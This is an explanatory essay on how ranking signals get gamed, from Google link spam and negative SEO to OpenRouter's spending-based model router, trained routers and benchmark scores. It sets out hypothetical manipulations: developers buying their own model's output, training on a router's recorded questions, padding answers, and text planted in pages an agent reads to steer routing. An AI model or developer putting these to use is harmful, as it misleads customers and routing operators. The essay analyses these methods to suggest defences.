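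According to Search Engine Land's *Google updates Penguin, says it now runs in real time*, the Penguin penalty originally applied to a whole site. Google updated the list of affected sites only from time to time, so an owner who had removed every bad link still had to wait for the next update before the penalty could be lifted.

### Sabotage by bad links

Punishing sites for bad links creates a problem that nofollow does not, because site owners can't control who links to them. A competitor can buy bad links and point them at a site to lower its rank, which people in the SEO business call negative SEO. A search engine cannot easily tell from the links whether the site's owner or a competitor bought them, and Penney's denial shows how hard it can be to establish who is responsible even after a newspaper investigation.

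Suppose a package of links costs $1,000 and brings a shop $10,000 in extra profit if Google misses it, and Google catches 80% of such packages. If Google simply ignores the links it catches, the shop gains $2,000 on average for its $1,000, so buying is worthwhile. If Google also imposes a penalty that costs the shop $20,000, the shop loses $15,000 on average, so a sensible owner won't buy. But a rival can now spend $1,000 on links to an honest shop and cause it an average loss of $14,000, even after counting the shop's gains when Google misses the links. Ignoring the links makes this attack pointless, but it lets spammers keep trying.

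Google first responded by letting site owners reject links. In October, Google's *A new tool to disavow links* (2012) introduced a tool mainly for owners whom Google had notified of a manual penalty for unnatural links. The tool's description, quoted in The Next Web's *Google’s Disavow Links tool lets site masters ask to exclude low-quality links* (2012), also covered owners who believed that links outside their control were harming them. An owner lists the links, and Google can leave them out of its assessment.

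When asked whether the tool could help against negative SEO, Google said that it designed its algorithms to prevent such attacks and that the vast majority of site owners need not worry, according to a copy of the reply posted by a member of the forum WebmasterWorld (2012). Google added that worried owners could use the tool anyway. The victim still has to notice the attack and pick out the harmful links without rejecting useful ones. A large company can pay somebody to do this, but a small shop may not know that the tool exists.

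Google changed Penguin in September 2016. Illyes (2016) wrote in *Penguin is now part of our core algorithm* that Penguin would devalue spam instead of affecting the ranking of a whole site. Google would also reassess sites continually, so improvements would usually take effect soon after its crawler returned. These changes greatly reduced what a saboteur could achieve. They also reduced the risk for link buyers, although Google kept manual penalties for cases its staff had reviewed.

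Google continued this approach with SpamBrain, an AI-based spam detection system it began using in 2018. In December 2022 Google announced that SpamBrain could now detect both sites that buy links and sites that exist to pass them on, and that it would use the system to neutralise such links, removing any credit they had passed. A site that had depended on them could still fall far in search rankings, which its owner might experience as a penalty, but a site that had never gained from bad links should have nothing to lose. Google later reported that SpamBrain had found 50 times as many link spam sites as the previous link spam update. That figure shows that detection improved, but it doesn't measure how much spam the system missed.

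People who run AI selectors face the same decision. If a tool directory removed every tool that had fake reviews, a company could get a competitor's tool removed by posting fake reviews of it. Discounting the reviews would be safer, unless there was good evidence of who wrote them.

### Whether link spam still works

There is little public evidence from 2024 onwards, and much of it comes from Google, which has an interest in convincing people that bought links are a waste of money. In March 2024 Google edited its spam policies to call links "a factor" in judging relevance instead of "an important factor". The next month Illyes told a search conference in Bulgaria that Google needed very few links to rank pages and had made links less important over the years.

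Two other sources are more useful because Google did not write them for site owners. In May 2024, a large set of Google's internal technical documentation became public. It describes a check that detects sudden bursts of links with spammy wording and labels the links that appeared during the burst. Google could use these labels to discount the links from an attack without affecting the site's older links. The documentation doesn't show whether Google used the check or how much it affected rankings.

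The other source is a set of notes from a February 2025 interview with the Google engineer Hyung-Jin Kim, which the US government filed as evidence in its antitrust case against Google. Kim described PageRank as a signal of a page's distance from a known good source, and said that it fed into Google's quality score. By his account, Google still uses links, in a form that closely resembles TrustRank.

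If that is right, a farm of worthless pages should achieve very little, because no trusted site links to it. But a paid link from a respected site brings the buyer's site closer to a trusted source, and it can look just like an honest recommendation. Such links probably still work when Google fails to recognise them as paid, though none of this evidence shows how often that happens.

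## OpenRouter: a router that followed customer spending

Customer spending should be a more reliable endorsement than links, because fake purchases cost more than fake links. On August 10, 2026, OpenRouter applied this idea to its Auto router, which picks a model for customers who don't want to choose one themselves. The router began to favour the models that OpenRouter's other customers were spending the most on. By late November it was using different signals.

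### How the router chose a model

OpenRouter's *Model Routing Powered by Wisdom of the Market* describes how the router chooses a model. Suppose a customer asks for help with a bug in a program. A small, fast model first sorts the request into one of about 30 task types, in this case code debugging. The router then ranks models by their share of what customers spent on code debugging over the past seven days. The router has five cost tiers, from "low" (the cheapest fifth of models) to "max" (the most expensive fifth). It sends the request to the highest-ranked model in the customer's tier and keeps the models below it as fallbacks.

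Each tier was a band with a floor as well as a ceiling, so a customer who chose "medium" would not get a model from the "low" band, however popular it was. Customers who set no tier got roughly the "low" band, so the contest among cheap models probably mattered most. With about 30 task types and five tiers, models competed in around 150 separate contests, each much smaller than OpenRouter as a whole.

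During a conversation, the router kept the same model as long as that model stayed among the leaders for the task. Switching would have made the customer pay for a new model to process everything said so far.

### Test results

OpenRouter compared the new router with its predecessor, which used routing software from the company NotDiamond. The table shows the score and running cost for each test.

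| Test | New, default | Old, default | New, max | Old, max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (knowledge) | 85.2%, $141 | 86.6%, $393 | 91.4%, $256 | 88.8%, $450 |
| τ³-bench Banking (agent tasks) | 20.6%, $156 | 21.0%, $320 | 31.6%, $168 | 7.2%, $99 |
| WideSearch (search) | 61.6%, $31 | 53.1%, $32 | 61.9%, $37 | 54.8%, $32 |
| DSQA (research) | 62.9%, $276 | 43.2%, $147 | 63.0%, $249 | 42.3%, $144 |
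| SWE-Atlas QnA (coding) | 30.4%, $297 | 30.4%, $464 | 60.7%, $1,325 | 2.4%, $206 |

At the default setting, the new router cost about a third less than the old one across the five tests, although it cost 88% more on the research test. It did much better on search and research, about the same on agent tasks and coding, and slightly worse on knowledge. At the maximum setting, it scored higher on every test but cost more on four of the five, including more than six times as much on coding.

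The old router's maximum setting was a weak baseline. According to OpenRouter's *Auto Router* guide from June 2026, this setting is meant to pick the most capable model regardless of cost. But it scored 2.4% on coding, while the same router's default setting scored 30.4%, so something was probably wrong with the maximum setting.

A single good model used for every request would have been a better baseline. *LLMRouterBench*, published in January 2026, found that OpenRouter's router at the time did not outperform the best single model. The launch figures show that following customers' spending was mostly an improvement on the old method, but they include no comparison with a single model, so they don't show whether it was better than having no router.

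### Spending compared with links

Customers who pay for a model see its answers, and on OpenRouter they can switch to another model by changing one line of code. Their spending therefore reflects some experience of the product, whereas someone who links to a web page may have only glanced at it.

However, a link is one decision, whereas spending also depends on how much work the customer has. A programmer may choose a model once and leave a program running on it for months. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) reports that OpenRouter handled 790 trillion tokens in October, 76% of them through access keys it had classified as belonging to agents, up from 8% a year earlier. Much of what looks like the choices of many people may come from a smaller number who each set up a busy program.

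Spending also goes up when a model is wasteful. It is the product of three things:

spending = number of tasks × tokens per task × price per token

Only the number of tasks directly reflects how often customers choose a model. Suppose two models both charge $1 per million tokens. Customers give model A 10,000 tasks, and it uses 20,000 tokens on each, for a total of $200. They give model B 6,000 tasks, but it uses 40,000 tokens on each, for a total of $240. Model B ranks first, though customers choose it less often. Sorting models into cost tiers reduces the effect of price but not of extra tokens.

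Caching has a similar effect. Agents repeatedly send the same text to a model, and most providers charge much less for text they have recently processed. OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026) calculates that a million tokens of typical agent work on Claude Sonnet 5 cost about $0.51 with caching and $2.08 without. Without caching, a model with the same prices and customers would record about four times the spending. A developer that makes its model cheaper to use could therefore lose rank, at least until the savings attract new customers.

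New models have a further disadvantage because they start with no spending. Nine days after launching the router, OpenRouter announced its sale to Stripe and described its purpose as giving users "every model on equal footing". But under the spending rule, the router sent a new model no requests until enough customers had tried it on their own. OpenRouter expected the router to catch up within days of customers moving to a new model, so the delay would be short for a well-known developer's model. A good model from an unknown company could wait much longer, like a good new website with no links.

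### Buying from yourself

Fake purchases are expensive for most people, but much cheaper for a developer buying from its own model. In a hypothetical example, customers spend $60,000 a week on the leading model in one task type and cost tier. A rival developer opens a customer account on OpenRouter and buys $60,000 worth of its own model's output for that kind of task.

OpenRouter adds no markup to the provider's price, so the $60,000 should come back to the developer as revenue. The developer loses OpenRouter's fee, which Doolpa, a technology site, put at 5.5% in May 2026. It also has to pay for the computing. If that costs 30% of the price, the weekly bill is:

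- Fee: 5.5% × $60,000 = $3,300
- Computing: 30% × $60,000 = $18,000
- Total: $21,300

A developer with idle machines would pay less, perhaps little more than the fee, while anyone buying the same amount from an unrelated provider would pay the full $63,300.

After computing costs, the developer keeps 70 cents of each dollar of genuine sales, so first place must bring in about $30,400 a week in extra genuine sales to cover the $21,300. OpenRouter's announcement doesn't give the Auto router's traffic, so an outsider could not easily tell which of the 150 contests were worth winning.

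Changing the price might be an even easier trick. A developer whose model came third in the "low" band could raise its price just enough to enter the "medium" band, where the competition might be weaker. Customers in that band would then pay more than before for the same model.

There is no documented case of a developer using either method on OpenRouter.

### Hy3 and free models

The most puzzling known case involves a different list, OpenRouter's main public ranking, which counts tokens. OpenRouter warns that it measures neither users nor spending. In late May 2026, Hy3 preview, a model from the Chinese company Tencent, ranked second, with over 50% more tokens than Claude. Yet hardly anyone was discussing the model online, and it compared poorly with other Chinese open models on Tencent's own published coding tests.

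OpenRouter's public data showed that only one provider, SiliconFlow in Singapore, was selling Hy3, while 13 were selling the top-ranked model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The five apps that used Hy3 most accounted for less than 1% of its traffic, which suggests that its rank did not come from a popular app making it the default, as sometimes happens. Hy3 had been free until about May 8. Usage did not drop sharply when customers had to start paying, and it then held steady for weeks.

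Price doesn't fully explain this. Hy3 had the lower list price, at $0.066 per million input tokens compared with $0.10 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. But after discounts for cached text, customers paid about $0.034 for Hy3 and only $0.018 for DeepSeek's model if they bought it from DeepSeek itself.

The best guess is that one large app with no connection to Tencent was using Hy3 to process data in bulk, which would explain the steady traffic and the lack of discussion. Nothing in the data shows that anybody faked the usage. A large company could have afforded to, since a trillion input tokens at $0.034 per million cost only $34,000. If Tencent had done this, though, it would have been paying SiliconFlow, so the money would not simply have come back to it as in the hypothetical example. If the guess is right, the token count in the ranking was correct, but readers could easily think that thousands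 of customers had chosen Hy3 when most of the usage came from one.

A developer can also increase its model's usage legally by giving the model away. In September 2025 the coding tool Kilo Code offered xAI's model Grok Code Fast 1 for free, and the model rose quickly in OpenRouter's ranking. In the ranking OpenRouter published on October 27, 2026, the free version of MiniMax M3.1 Flash ranked fourth with 12.6 trillion tokens in a week, more than ten times its total for the week before. The paid version, which OpenRouter lists separately, had 1.47 trillion.

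A giveaway isn't gaming from the point of view of the people who benefit from using the free model, but it misleads a buyer who takes the model's rank as a sign that people think it is worth paying for. Spending is clearly the better signal here, because free tokens add nothing to it. A giveaway can still raise spending later if people keep using the model after the free period, as they largely did with Hy3. According to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*, the paid version of MiniMax M3.1 Flash had reached 4.64 trillion tokens a week by early December, about three times its October figure. The free trial may have helped, though the ranking doesn't show why people chose the model.

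### When the router follows itself

The spending figures might also have included purchases made through the router. If so, the router's own past choices would have counted in favor of the models it had picked.

In the earlier example, suppose $45,000 of the leader's $60,000 comes from customers who chose the model themselves and $15,000 comes from requests sent by the router. A rival gets $35,000 from its own customers and nothing from the router. For one week, the rival's developer also spends $26,000 on its own model. This raises the rival's total to $61,000, so it takes first place and the router starts sending its traffic there. The developer keeps buying for a second week while this traffic builds up in the seven-day figures, then stops.

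- Former leader: $45,000 from its own customers
- Rival: $35,000 from its own customers + $15,000 from the router = $50,000

The rival stays in first place even though customers choose to spend less on it. Two weeks of fake purchases cost $2,860 in fees, plus computing, and the lead could last indefinitely. If the router ignored the traffic it routed itself, the rival would drop back to second place soon after it stopped buying.

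The loop would also protect an honest leader from a better newcomer. The leader would get $15,000 a week from the router, so the newcomer could overtake it only by attracting over $15,000 a week more than the leader from customers who choose for themselves.

It is unclear whether OpenRouter excluded the router's own traffic, since neither the launch announcement nor the guide OpenRouter was publishing in September mentions doing so. Excluding it would have been easy, because customers name the router in each request. OpenRouter already excludes resellers' activity from the charts in its newsletter.

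OpenRouter likened the router to a market index that becomes more efficient as more people use OpenRouter. But an index fund can rely on market prices because other investors study the companies. Similarly, additional users improve the router's information only if they choose models themselves. Customers who leave the choice to the router add no information, and if their spending counts toward the ranking, it makes the ranking look better supported than it is.

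### Defences against fake spending

OpenRouter could have made self-buying harder by limiting how much each account counts. Suppose the leader's $60,000 comes from 400 small customers who spend $50 each and one large app that spends $40,000. The table shows what a rival with no customers would need to match the leader under three rules.

| Rule | The leader's score | What the rival needs |
|---|---|---|
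| Count all spending | $60,000 | 1 account spending $60,000 |
| Count at most $500 per account | $20,500 | 41 accounts spending $500 each |
| Count paying accounts | 401 | 401 accounts spending a few dollars each |

Limits on each account reduce the money needed to fake spending but increase the number of accounts needed. Counting accounts alone would be a poor defence on a platform where anybody can sign up online. At $5 per account, the rival would need to buy only $2,005 of its own output, and most of that money would come back to it. A cap of $500 is a reasonable compromise, but the platform would also need to check that 41 accounts belong to 41 different customers.

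OpenRouter could check how old accounts are, whether they share a payment card, and whether they buy from several developers, as real customers often do. It could also start from customers it has vetted, as TrustRank started from trusted sites. Stripe's experience with payments might help. Each check would exclude some real customers, especially new ones.

A cap on each account also discards useful evidence. A company that spends $40,000 a week on a model has good reason to test it carefully, so its choice is probably better evidence of quality than that of a customer who spends $50. But a cap would stop one large app from deciding a contest for everybody else. If a single app generated Hy3's traffic, a cap would have kept that app from influencing the router much.

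Self-buying is cheap because the seller gets the money back. Excluding accounts that belong to a model's developer or provider leaves only outside customers, who normally don't get their money back. The developer could get around this rule by secretly refunding an outside customer. OpenRouter would still record the full price, because the refund would not pass through its accounts. The developer would at least need an accomplice, who might reveal the scheme.

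As with bad links, ignoring suspicious purchases would be safer than demoting the model. If OpenRouter wrongly ignored an honest customer's purchases, the customer would lose only a little influence over the ranking.

The most useful combination is probably to exclude the router's own traffic and affiliated accounts, and to cap the rest. Excluding routed traffic has almost no downside and stops a short burst of fake spending from having a lasting effect. A cap works much better once OpenRouter can tell real customers apart. None of these rules would correct for wasteful models, because real customers pay for the extra tokens.

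### The move away from spending

The change came after September 7, when OpenRouter's *Auto Router* guide still described the ranking by seven-day spending. By November 20, its *Auto Router* product page listed task difficulty, benchmark results, live prices and caching instead, and did not mention spending.

The change may have begun by October. OpenRouter's current guide calls part of the new system the "Jev router", and a model named Jev handled more than 600 million short requests in the week beginning October 19, more than any other model listed by name. This evidence is weak because OpenRouter also offers models of this kind for other sorting jobs.

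OpenRouter's documentation doesn't explain why the company stopped using spending as the signal, and there is no evidence that gaming was the reason. The old method treated every debugging request in the same cost tier alike, so a missing comma and a bug that a whole team had failed to fix would go to the same model. That weakness alone may explain the change.

In OpenRouter's current version, a fast model rates eleven aspects of each request, including how difficult it is and whether a bigger model would help. The router weighs these ratings against test results, current prices and how much of the conversation a model has already cached. It also sets how much reasoning the chosen model does. The router now has three cost tiers, and its default setting costs more per task than the previous version did.

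The new router may also switch models during a task if the current model keeps making the same error or writing code that fails tests. These failures occur on the customer's own task, so a developer would find it hard to reduce them without improving the model. The router can't use them to choose the first model, because they appear only after the work has started.

OpenRouter now also shows customers, on request, which models the router considered, which one it picked and why. It publishes regular tests comparing its routers with single models, a comparison that was missing in August. A developer that suspects the router of treating its model unfairly can at least look for a pattern in the results.

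OpenRouter's rankings page still has a section on customer spending for each type of task, so a developer could still gain from inflating that spending. People who read a ranking can question a surprising result, as they did with Hy3, whereas the August router acted on the numbers automatically.

With the current router, developers can adjust other things, including their prices. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) counted 252 price changes among 374 paid models during the month. Half of them returned a model to a price from the previous 30 days. Such swings have many possible causes, and a price cut benefits customers while it lasts. But a router that follows live prices could start sending work to a model during a brief discount, and the cost of switching could keep a long conversation on that model after the price went back up.

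## Routers that choose by test score and price

OpenRouter's current router weighs test results against prices, and many other routers make a similar tradeoff using predictions. A small model, trained on records of how various models handled past requests, estimates each model's chance of succeeding on a new one. The router then decides whether a better chance of success is worth the extra money. A few high-volume customers cannot distort these predictions the way they can distort spending figures, but a developer can still influence the records, the cost estimate and the price.

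### The selection formula

The usual rule is to pick the model with the highest value of:

*p*(*m*, *q*) − λ · cost(*m*)

Here *q* is the request, not quality as before, and *p*(*m*, *q*) is the predicted chance that model *m* handles it well. The number λ (lambda) sets how much chance of success the customer will give up to save money. If λ is one percentage point for each cent of cost, the customer will pay up to one cent more for each extra point, which values a successful answer at $1.

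In the hypothetical example below, a request costs 1 cent on a small model and 10 cents on a big one. The big model therefore has to score more than 9 points higher to get the request.

| Requests | Small model succeeds | Big model succeeds | Big model's lead | Router's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 easy | 97% | 98% | 1 point | Small |
| 300 fairly easy | 85% | 92% | 7 points | Small |
| 200 fairly hard | 78% | 90% | 12 points | Big |
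| 100 hard | 40% | 80% | 40 points | Big |

The router spends $37 on these 1,000 requests and gets 903 right. The big model alone would get 928 right for $100. If each success is worth $1 to the customer, routing leaves the customer $38 better off.

RouteLLM, a router from 2024, learned from people's preferences between answers to make this kind of choice. It had only one strong model and one weak one to choose between, so a single cut-off determined which it picked. Later routers choose among dozens of models.

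### A router built on votes

Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, built one of these later routers from votes on Chatbot Arena, the leaderboard since renamed LM Arena. An ordinary leaderboard gives each model one rating for all requests, which is little use to someone who only writes database queries in SQL. Only 0.6% of the requests on Chatbot Arena were about SQL, and a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so the site would have had to collect around a million votes in total to produce one.

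Frick and colleagues trained a language model on up to 1.5 million votes covering 130 models. For each request, it produces a Bradley–Terry rating of every model on that request alone. In January 2025 they entered four versions of this router on Chatbot Arena as if each were a single model. With no limit on cost, the best version scored 1389, against 1364 for Gemini-exp-1206, the strongest of the 34 models it could choose from.

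A lead of 25 points means winning about 54% of comparisons. The true gain may be smaller, because the best of the four versions was the second smallest, so its unusually high score could be luck. Still, all four beat Gemini-exp-1206. The largest version also beat each individual model in its pool on LiveBench, a test with checkable answers, so the router had learned more than voters' preferences.

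When cost matters, this router uses a spending limit instead of λ. It maximizes the chance of winning while keeping the average cost within the limit. Suppose the limit is 1 cent, the best model for a request costs 2 cents and a weaker one costs 0.4 cents. The router sends a random 37.5% of such requests to the best model and the rest to the weaker one, for an average of exactly 1 cent. If the best model's cost falls to 1.5 cents, its share rises to about 55%.

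### Cloudflare's Auto Router

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, also sells access to AI models through a service called AI Gateway. On September 30, 2026, it added a router that balances expected quality against token costs, as Cloudflare's *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026) explains. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway, Picking a Model per Request* (2026) reports that the router scores each request on its complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. In Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten points below Claude Opus 5.5's, at a third of the cost.

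Whether that is a good deal depends on how much a failure costs the customer. If a task costs 30 cents with Opus, it costs 10 cents with the router. The router also fails on one more task in ten, so the customer saves $2 for each extra failure. That is worthwhile if the customer can just press a button to try again, but not if a programmer has to spend ten minutes finding the mistake. As with OpenRouter's launch figures, the comparison can't show whether a single cheaper model would have done as well.

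InfoQ reports that practitioners doubted whether the score for stakes would stay reliable over a long agent session. Late in a session, an agent may send a request as short as "yes, go ahead", which looks trivial even if it approves the deletion of a customer database.

### What a developer can change

A developer gains the most traffic by improving a model on requests near the decision boundary, where the formula rates two models equally. Suppose the small model's developer raises its success rate on the hard requests in the table from 40% to 60%. The big model still leads by 20 points, so the small model gets no extra traffic. If the developer instead raises the small model's success rate on the fairly hard requests from 78% to 82%, the big model's lead falls to 8 points and all 200 of those requests go to the small model.

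This is improvement, but customers gain little from it. On those 200 requests, their success rate falls by 8 points and they save 9 cents per request, a net benefit worth 1 cent per request. People who use the small model without a router would have gained far more from the other change. The boundary also leaves a developer room to cut quality. The small model's success rate on easy requests could fall from 97% to 90%, perhaps because its developer switched to a version that is cheaper to run, and the router would still send it all 400.

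A developer can also raise a model's results on the data used to train the router. This is improvement if the model gets equally better at similar requests from customers, and gaming if it has only learned the questions in the records. Suppose training on those questions raises the small model's recorded success on fairly hard requests from 78% to 84%, while its real success stays at 78%. The large model's recorded lead falls to 6 points, so the router sends all 200 of these requests to the small model. The real lead is still 12 points. At one cent per point, customers lose 12 cents of value per request to save 9 cents, which leaves them 3 cents worse off.

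The formula limits the damage. With 6 points of gaming, the router still uses the big model whenever its real lead is more than 15 points, so the customer loses at most 6 points on any request, net of savings. The limit grows with the amount of gaming, so a model that had memorised most of the records could do serious harm.

Answer length matters because customers pay by the token, so a model that gets the same result in fewer tokens is a better product. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5's list price was 20% lower than its predecessor's, but that Anthropic put the saving on typical work at about 40% because the model also used fewer tokens. If cheaper caching played no part, it used about a quarter fewer. If the big model in the table became 40% cheaper, it would need a lead of only 5 points and would take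 over the 300 fairly easy requests.

Shortening a model's answers is gaming if users then have to ask for what was left out. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (2026) describes a user who asks for a proof and then has to ask the model to justify one of its steps. A router that counts the cost of each request would record two cheap answers, though the user waited twice and may have paid for the model to read the conversation again. Counting the cost of each finished task would remove the advantage of leaving work out.

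A dishonest provider can inflate its bills by padding answers with meaningless tokens, as Cao, Wang and colleagues point out in *Pay for The Second-Best Service*. Under OpenRouter's old spending rule, padding would also have raised a model's rank. A router that measures answer length would instead send the model fewer requests, giving providers a reason not to pad. However, Frick and colleagues used each model's average length across all its answers on Chatbot Arena, so a model that gives short answers to easy questions and very long answers to hard ones would look cheaper for hard questions than it is.

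A price cut is the simplest improvement, since every customer benefits, but prices have several parts and a router may count only some of them. Frick and colleagues estimated cost from the output price alone, which is reasonable for short chat questions but would be a mistake for an agent that reads 50,000 tokens and writes 1,000. Suppose a developer charges $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, then changes the prices to $1.50 and $2.50. A router using only the output price would estimate that the cost had halved, while the agent's actual cost would rise from 5.5 cents to 7.75 cents.

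- Cost that the router counts: falls from 0.5 cents to 0.25 cents
- Cost that the customer pays: rises from 5.5 cents to 7.75 cents

Temporary discounts are harder to judge, as are the price swings on OpenRouter. From August 19 to September 18, 2026, AI Gateway sold OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at half price, according to Cloudflare's *Changelog* (2026). Auto Router launched 12 days after the offer ended, so the discount can't have won the model any traffic from the router, but a similar offer today could.

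No documented case shows a developer gaming a trained router in any of these ways. If one did, a good way to detect it would be to compare the router's predictions with actual results. Suppose a router predicts 84% success for the small model on fairly hard requests, and the company running it checks 400 of the answers and finds that 78% succeeded. Chance would seldom produce a gap that large, because the standard error is about 2 points. The company could subtract 6 points from its future predictions for that model without proving what caused the gap. This works well for code, which people can test automatically, but much less well for advice or essays.

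### The cheapest model above the line

On April 21, 2026, OpenRouter released a router for programming with a much simpler rule. OpenRouter's *Pareto Code Router* (2026) presents the router as a way to get a strong coding model without committing to a specific one. According to OpenRouter's guide, *Pareto Router*, it groups a shortlist of models into three tiers by coding score and sends each request to the cheapest available model in the customer's tier, which is the high tier by default. The medium tier also includes the high-tier models, and the low tier includes the whole shortlist, so a high-tier model with a low enough price can be chosen in all three.

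The score comes from a test of 132 tasks. In each task, an agent has to change a real open-source project. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, runs the test and grades whether the change is good enough for the project's maintainer to accept. The router never uses a model that Artificial Analysis hasn't scored, so a new developer can't compete until Artificial Analysis tests its model.

Suppose the shortlist has nine models with evenly spaced scores, and clustering puts three in each group. Two models, Alder and Birch, are on either side of the line between the high and medium groups.

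| Model | Score | Price per million tokens | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stronger models | 0.50 and 0.48 | $15 and $12 | High |
| Alder | 0.46 | $8 | High |
| Birch | 0.44 | $5 | Medium |
| Five weaker models | 0.42 to 0.34 | $4 or less | Medium or low |

Alder is the cheapest model in the high tier, so it gets every request there. Birch gets no requests in any tier, because cheaper models get them in the other two. If Birch completed one more of the 132 tasks, its score would rise by about 0.008. A common clustering method, which keeps scores as close as possible to their group's average, would then place Birch in the high tier. Birch would be the cheapest model there, so it would get all of Alder's requests, and Alder would become a fallback for when Birch is unavailable.

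The standard error of a score based on 132 tasks can be as large as 0.04, about five times the change that moved Birch, so chance could easily determine which company gets the traffic. Clustering makes such close cases less common because it tends to put boundaries in wide gaps between scores, but when scores are evenly spread, a boundary has to separate two similar models.

Customers lose little when Birch replaces Alder, since they get nearly the same quality for $5 instead of $8. The rule has a worse effect on what developers build. The model that scores 0.50 gets no requests unless cheaper ones fail, and Alder's developer would gain nothing by raising its score to 0.47. Developers do best by offering the cheapest model that just qualifies, much as the parents in the school example bought exactly enough books. A gamed score could do far more harm under this rule than under the formula,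 because a cheap model that deserved 0.34 but scored 0.47 would get every request from customers who had asked for a top coder.

The boundaries between tiers also move, and OpenRouter warns that a strong new release can push existing models into a lower tier. If a tenth model joined the shortlist with a score of 0.60, the same clustering method would put it alone in the high group. Unless OpenRouter sets a minimum tier size, the new model would get every request from customers who hadn't set a tier, whatever it charged.

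In another version of the guide, apparently older, OpenRouter sets the tiers by percentile, meaning the share of tested models that a model beats. That rule had a different weakness, because a model could move up without changing. A model that beats 75 of 100 others is at the 75th percentile, but if 25 weaker models are added, it beats 100 of 125 and rises to the 80th. A developer could have released weak models to lift its main one, though they would have counted only if Artificial Analysis tested them. Grouping the shortlist by actual scores makes this much harder.

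### Tuning a model to receive more requests

In at least one research proposal, developers would adjust a model's parameters (the numbers set during training) so that routers send it more and better requests. The proposal compares this with SEO for web pages. Its research questions are whether fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) can win small models more requests, how much computing that would take, and how it would affect users and the cost of the whole system.

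The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, probably sponsored the project, though the evidence is indirect. The proposal is on the same website as the foundation's *RIG Open Problems*, a list of questions from its Robust Incentives Group. IQ.wiki's *Davide Crapis* describes these problems as a way to fund outside teams and mentions one called "Credible LLM Markets and AI-MEV". The project doesn't appear to have published any results.

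The method is plausible, but it would be slower than SEO. Changing a model's parameters has no immediate effect on a router that predicts before any model answers. The developer would first have to find the boundary by sending many requests through the router and noting which model handled each one, which OpenRouter's coding router reports in every response. The developer would then train on requests that the router narrowly sent to a rival, and wait for somebody to test the new version and update the router's records.

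Naming the model in each response helps customers check the router, but it also helps developers tune their models for it. OpenRouter is still right to name the model, because most customers would have no other way to check. A company that trains models has the resources to work out where the router switches between models without being told the names.

The "better" requests in the proposal deserve more suspicion than the extra ones. A provider that charges a fixed price per request would earn most from requests that need short answers, so its developer might train the model to excel at those and neglect the rest. Some users would get a better model, but the developer would have chosen them because they are profitable.

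### What game theory says about competing providers

Several papers treat routing as a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and the other sees that move and responds. In *Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game* (2025), providers set prices and users then choose according to cost, quality of service and their own preferences. One finding is that a provider can raise its price and still gain market share if its performance improves enough. The same follows from the selection formula. If λ counts each cent of price as one point of score, a model whose price rises by 2 cents and whose score rises by 5 points gains 3 points on its rivals.

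Providers in that model compete openly, but Cao and colleagues consider providers that may cheat by padding answers or secretly running a cheaper model than the one they advertise. The user sends a long series of requests and can divide them among several providers, rewarding good service with more work. This lets the user secure roughly the value that the second-best provider could offer. If the best provider could deliver 10 cents of value per request and its nearest rival 8, the best one must give the user about 8 cents to retain the work and can keep the other 2.

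For the same reason, the small model in the table could get worse at easy requests without losing any of them. The next-best option limits how well a router can protect its customers, so they have an interest in keeping several strong models available, including some they rarely use. The theory also depends on users being able to tell good service from bad, and for many requests they can't, at least not soon enough to switch.

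### Added text that changes the route

A router estimates each request's difficulty from its text, so the wording can change which model it picks. Extra text that doesn't change the task can make an easy request look hard, and make the router more likely to send it to an expensive model. That model's developer and provider would gain from the extra sales, but they seldom write the requests. A user who pays a flat monthly fee has a more direct motive, because the extra text gets them a better model while someone else pays for it. A saboteur might also use such text to run up a company's bill.

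Agents make it easier to influence a router's choice because much of what they send to a model comes from web pages, documents and tools. Whoever wrote those can affect which model is chosen without having an account with the router. The user sees a correct answer and a slightly higher bill, so nobody has much reason to investigate.

Companies can limit the losses even if they can't stop the trick. AI Gateway lets a customer cap spending on a particular model, for example at $50 a day per user, and flags sessions that cost far more than a user's normal ones. But a cap also blocks honest users on days when their work is unusually hard. A router could instead estimate difficulty from the user's own words and ignore text from outside sources, but it would then underestimate some tasks. For example, a short question about a long contract is often hard because of the contract.

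## Leaked test answers and traps for copying

Routing by test scores assumes that each model worked out its own answers, but a model can score just as well if the answers were in its training data. Google faced a similar problem in 2010, when it suspected a rival search engine of copying its results. It set a trap, and AI researchers now set similar traps for models.

### Google's trap for Bing

Around May 2010, Google noticed that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was doing surprisingly well on rare misspellings. Search Engine Land's *Google: Bing Is Cheating, Copying Our Search Results* (2011) gives the example of "torsoraphy". Google corrected this to "tarsorrhaphy", a medical procedure, and listed the Wikipedia page about it first. Bing didn't correct the spelling but still put the same page first. In October, Google also saw the two engines' top ten results overlap markedly more often.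 Neither observation proved copying, since two good search engines should often agree.

Google then made up about 100 queries that nobody would type, such as "hiybbprqag", and wrote temporary code that put an unrelated page at the top of its own results for each one. Before this, Google and Bing had found nothing for these queries, or only a few poor matches. From December 17, about 20 Google engineers ran the queries at home in Internet Explorer, with the Bing toolbar switched on, and clicked the planted results. Two weeks later, some of the planted pages began to appear in Bing. Bing showed the planted page for between 7 and 9 of the 100 queries, depending on when Google checked.

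Microsoft denied copying. ITPro's *Microsoft and Google squabble over copy claims* reports that Harry Shum, the vice president in charge of Bing, said it used click data from customers who had agreed to share it, "as one of many inputs". Both accounts can be true. Bing presumably took the engineers' clicks as a sign that the page suited the query, and it had no other signs for a nonsense word. Clicks would have mattered much less for an ordinary search, so the test showed that Google's results could reach Bing, but not how much Bing depended on them.

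A trap is planted information that a rival can know only by copying, so a match is strong evidence of copying. Finding no match is only weak evidence that a rival didn't copy, since more than 90 of Google's traps caught nothing. If each trap has an 8% chance of working, independently of the others, ten traps would expose a copier only 57% of the time, while 100 would almost always do so.

### How contamination raises a score

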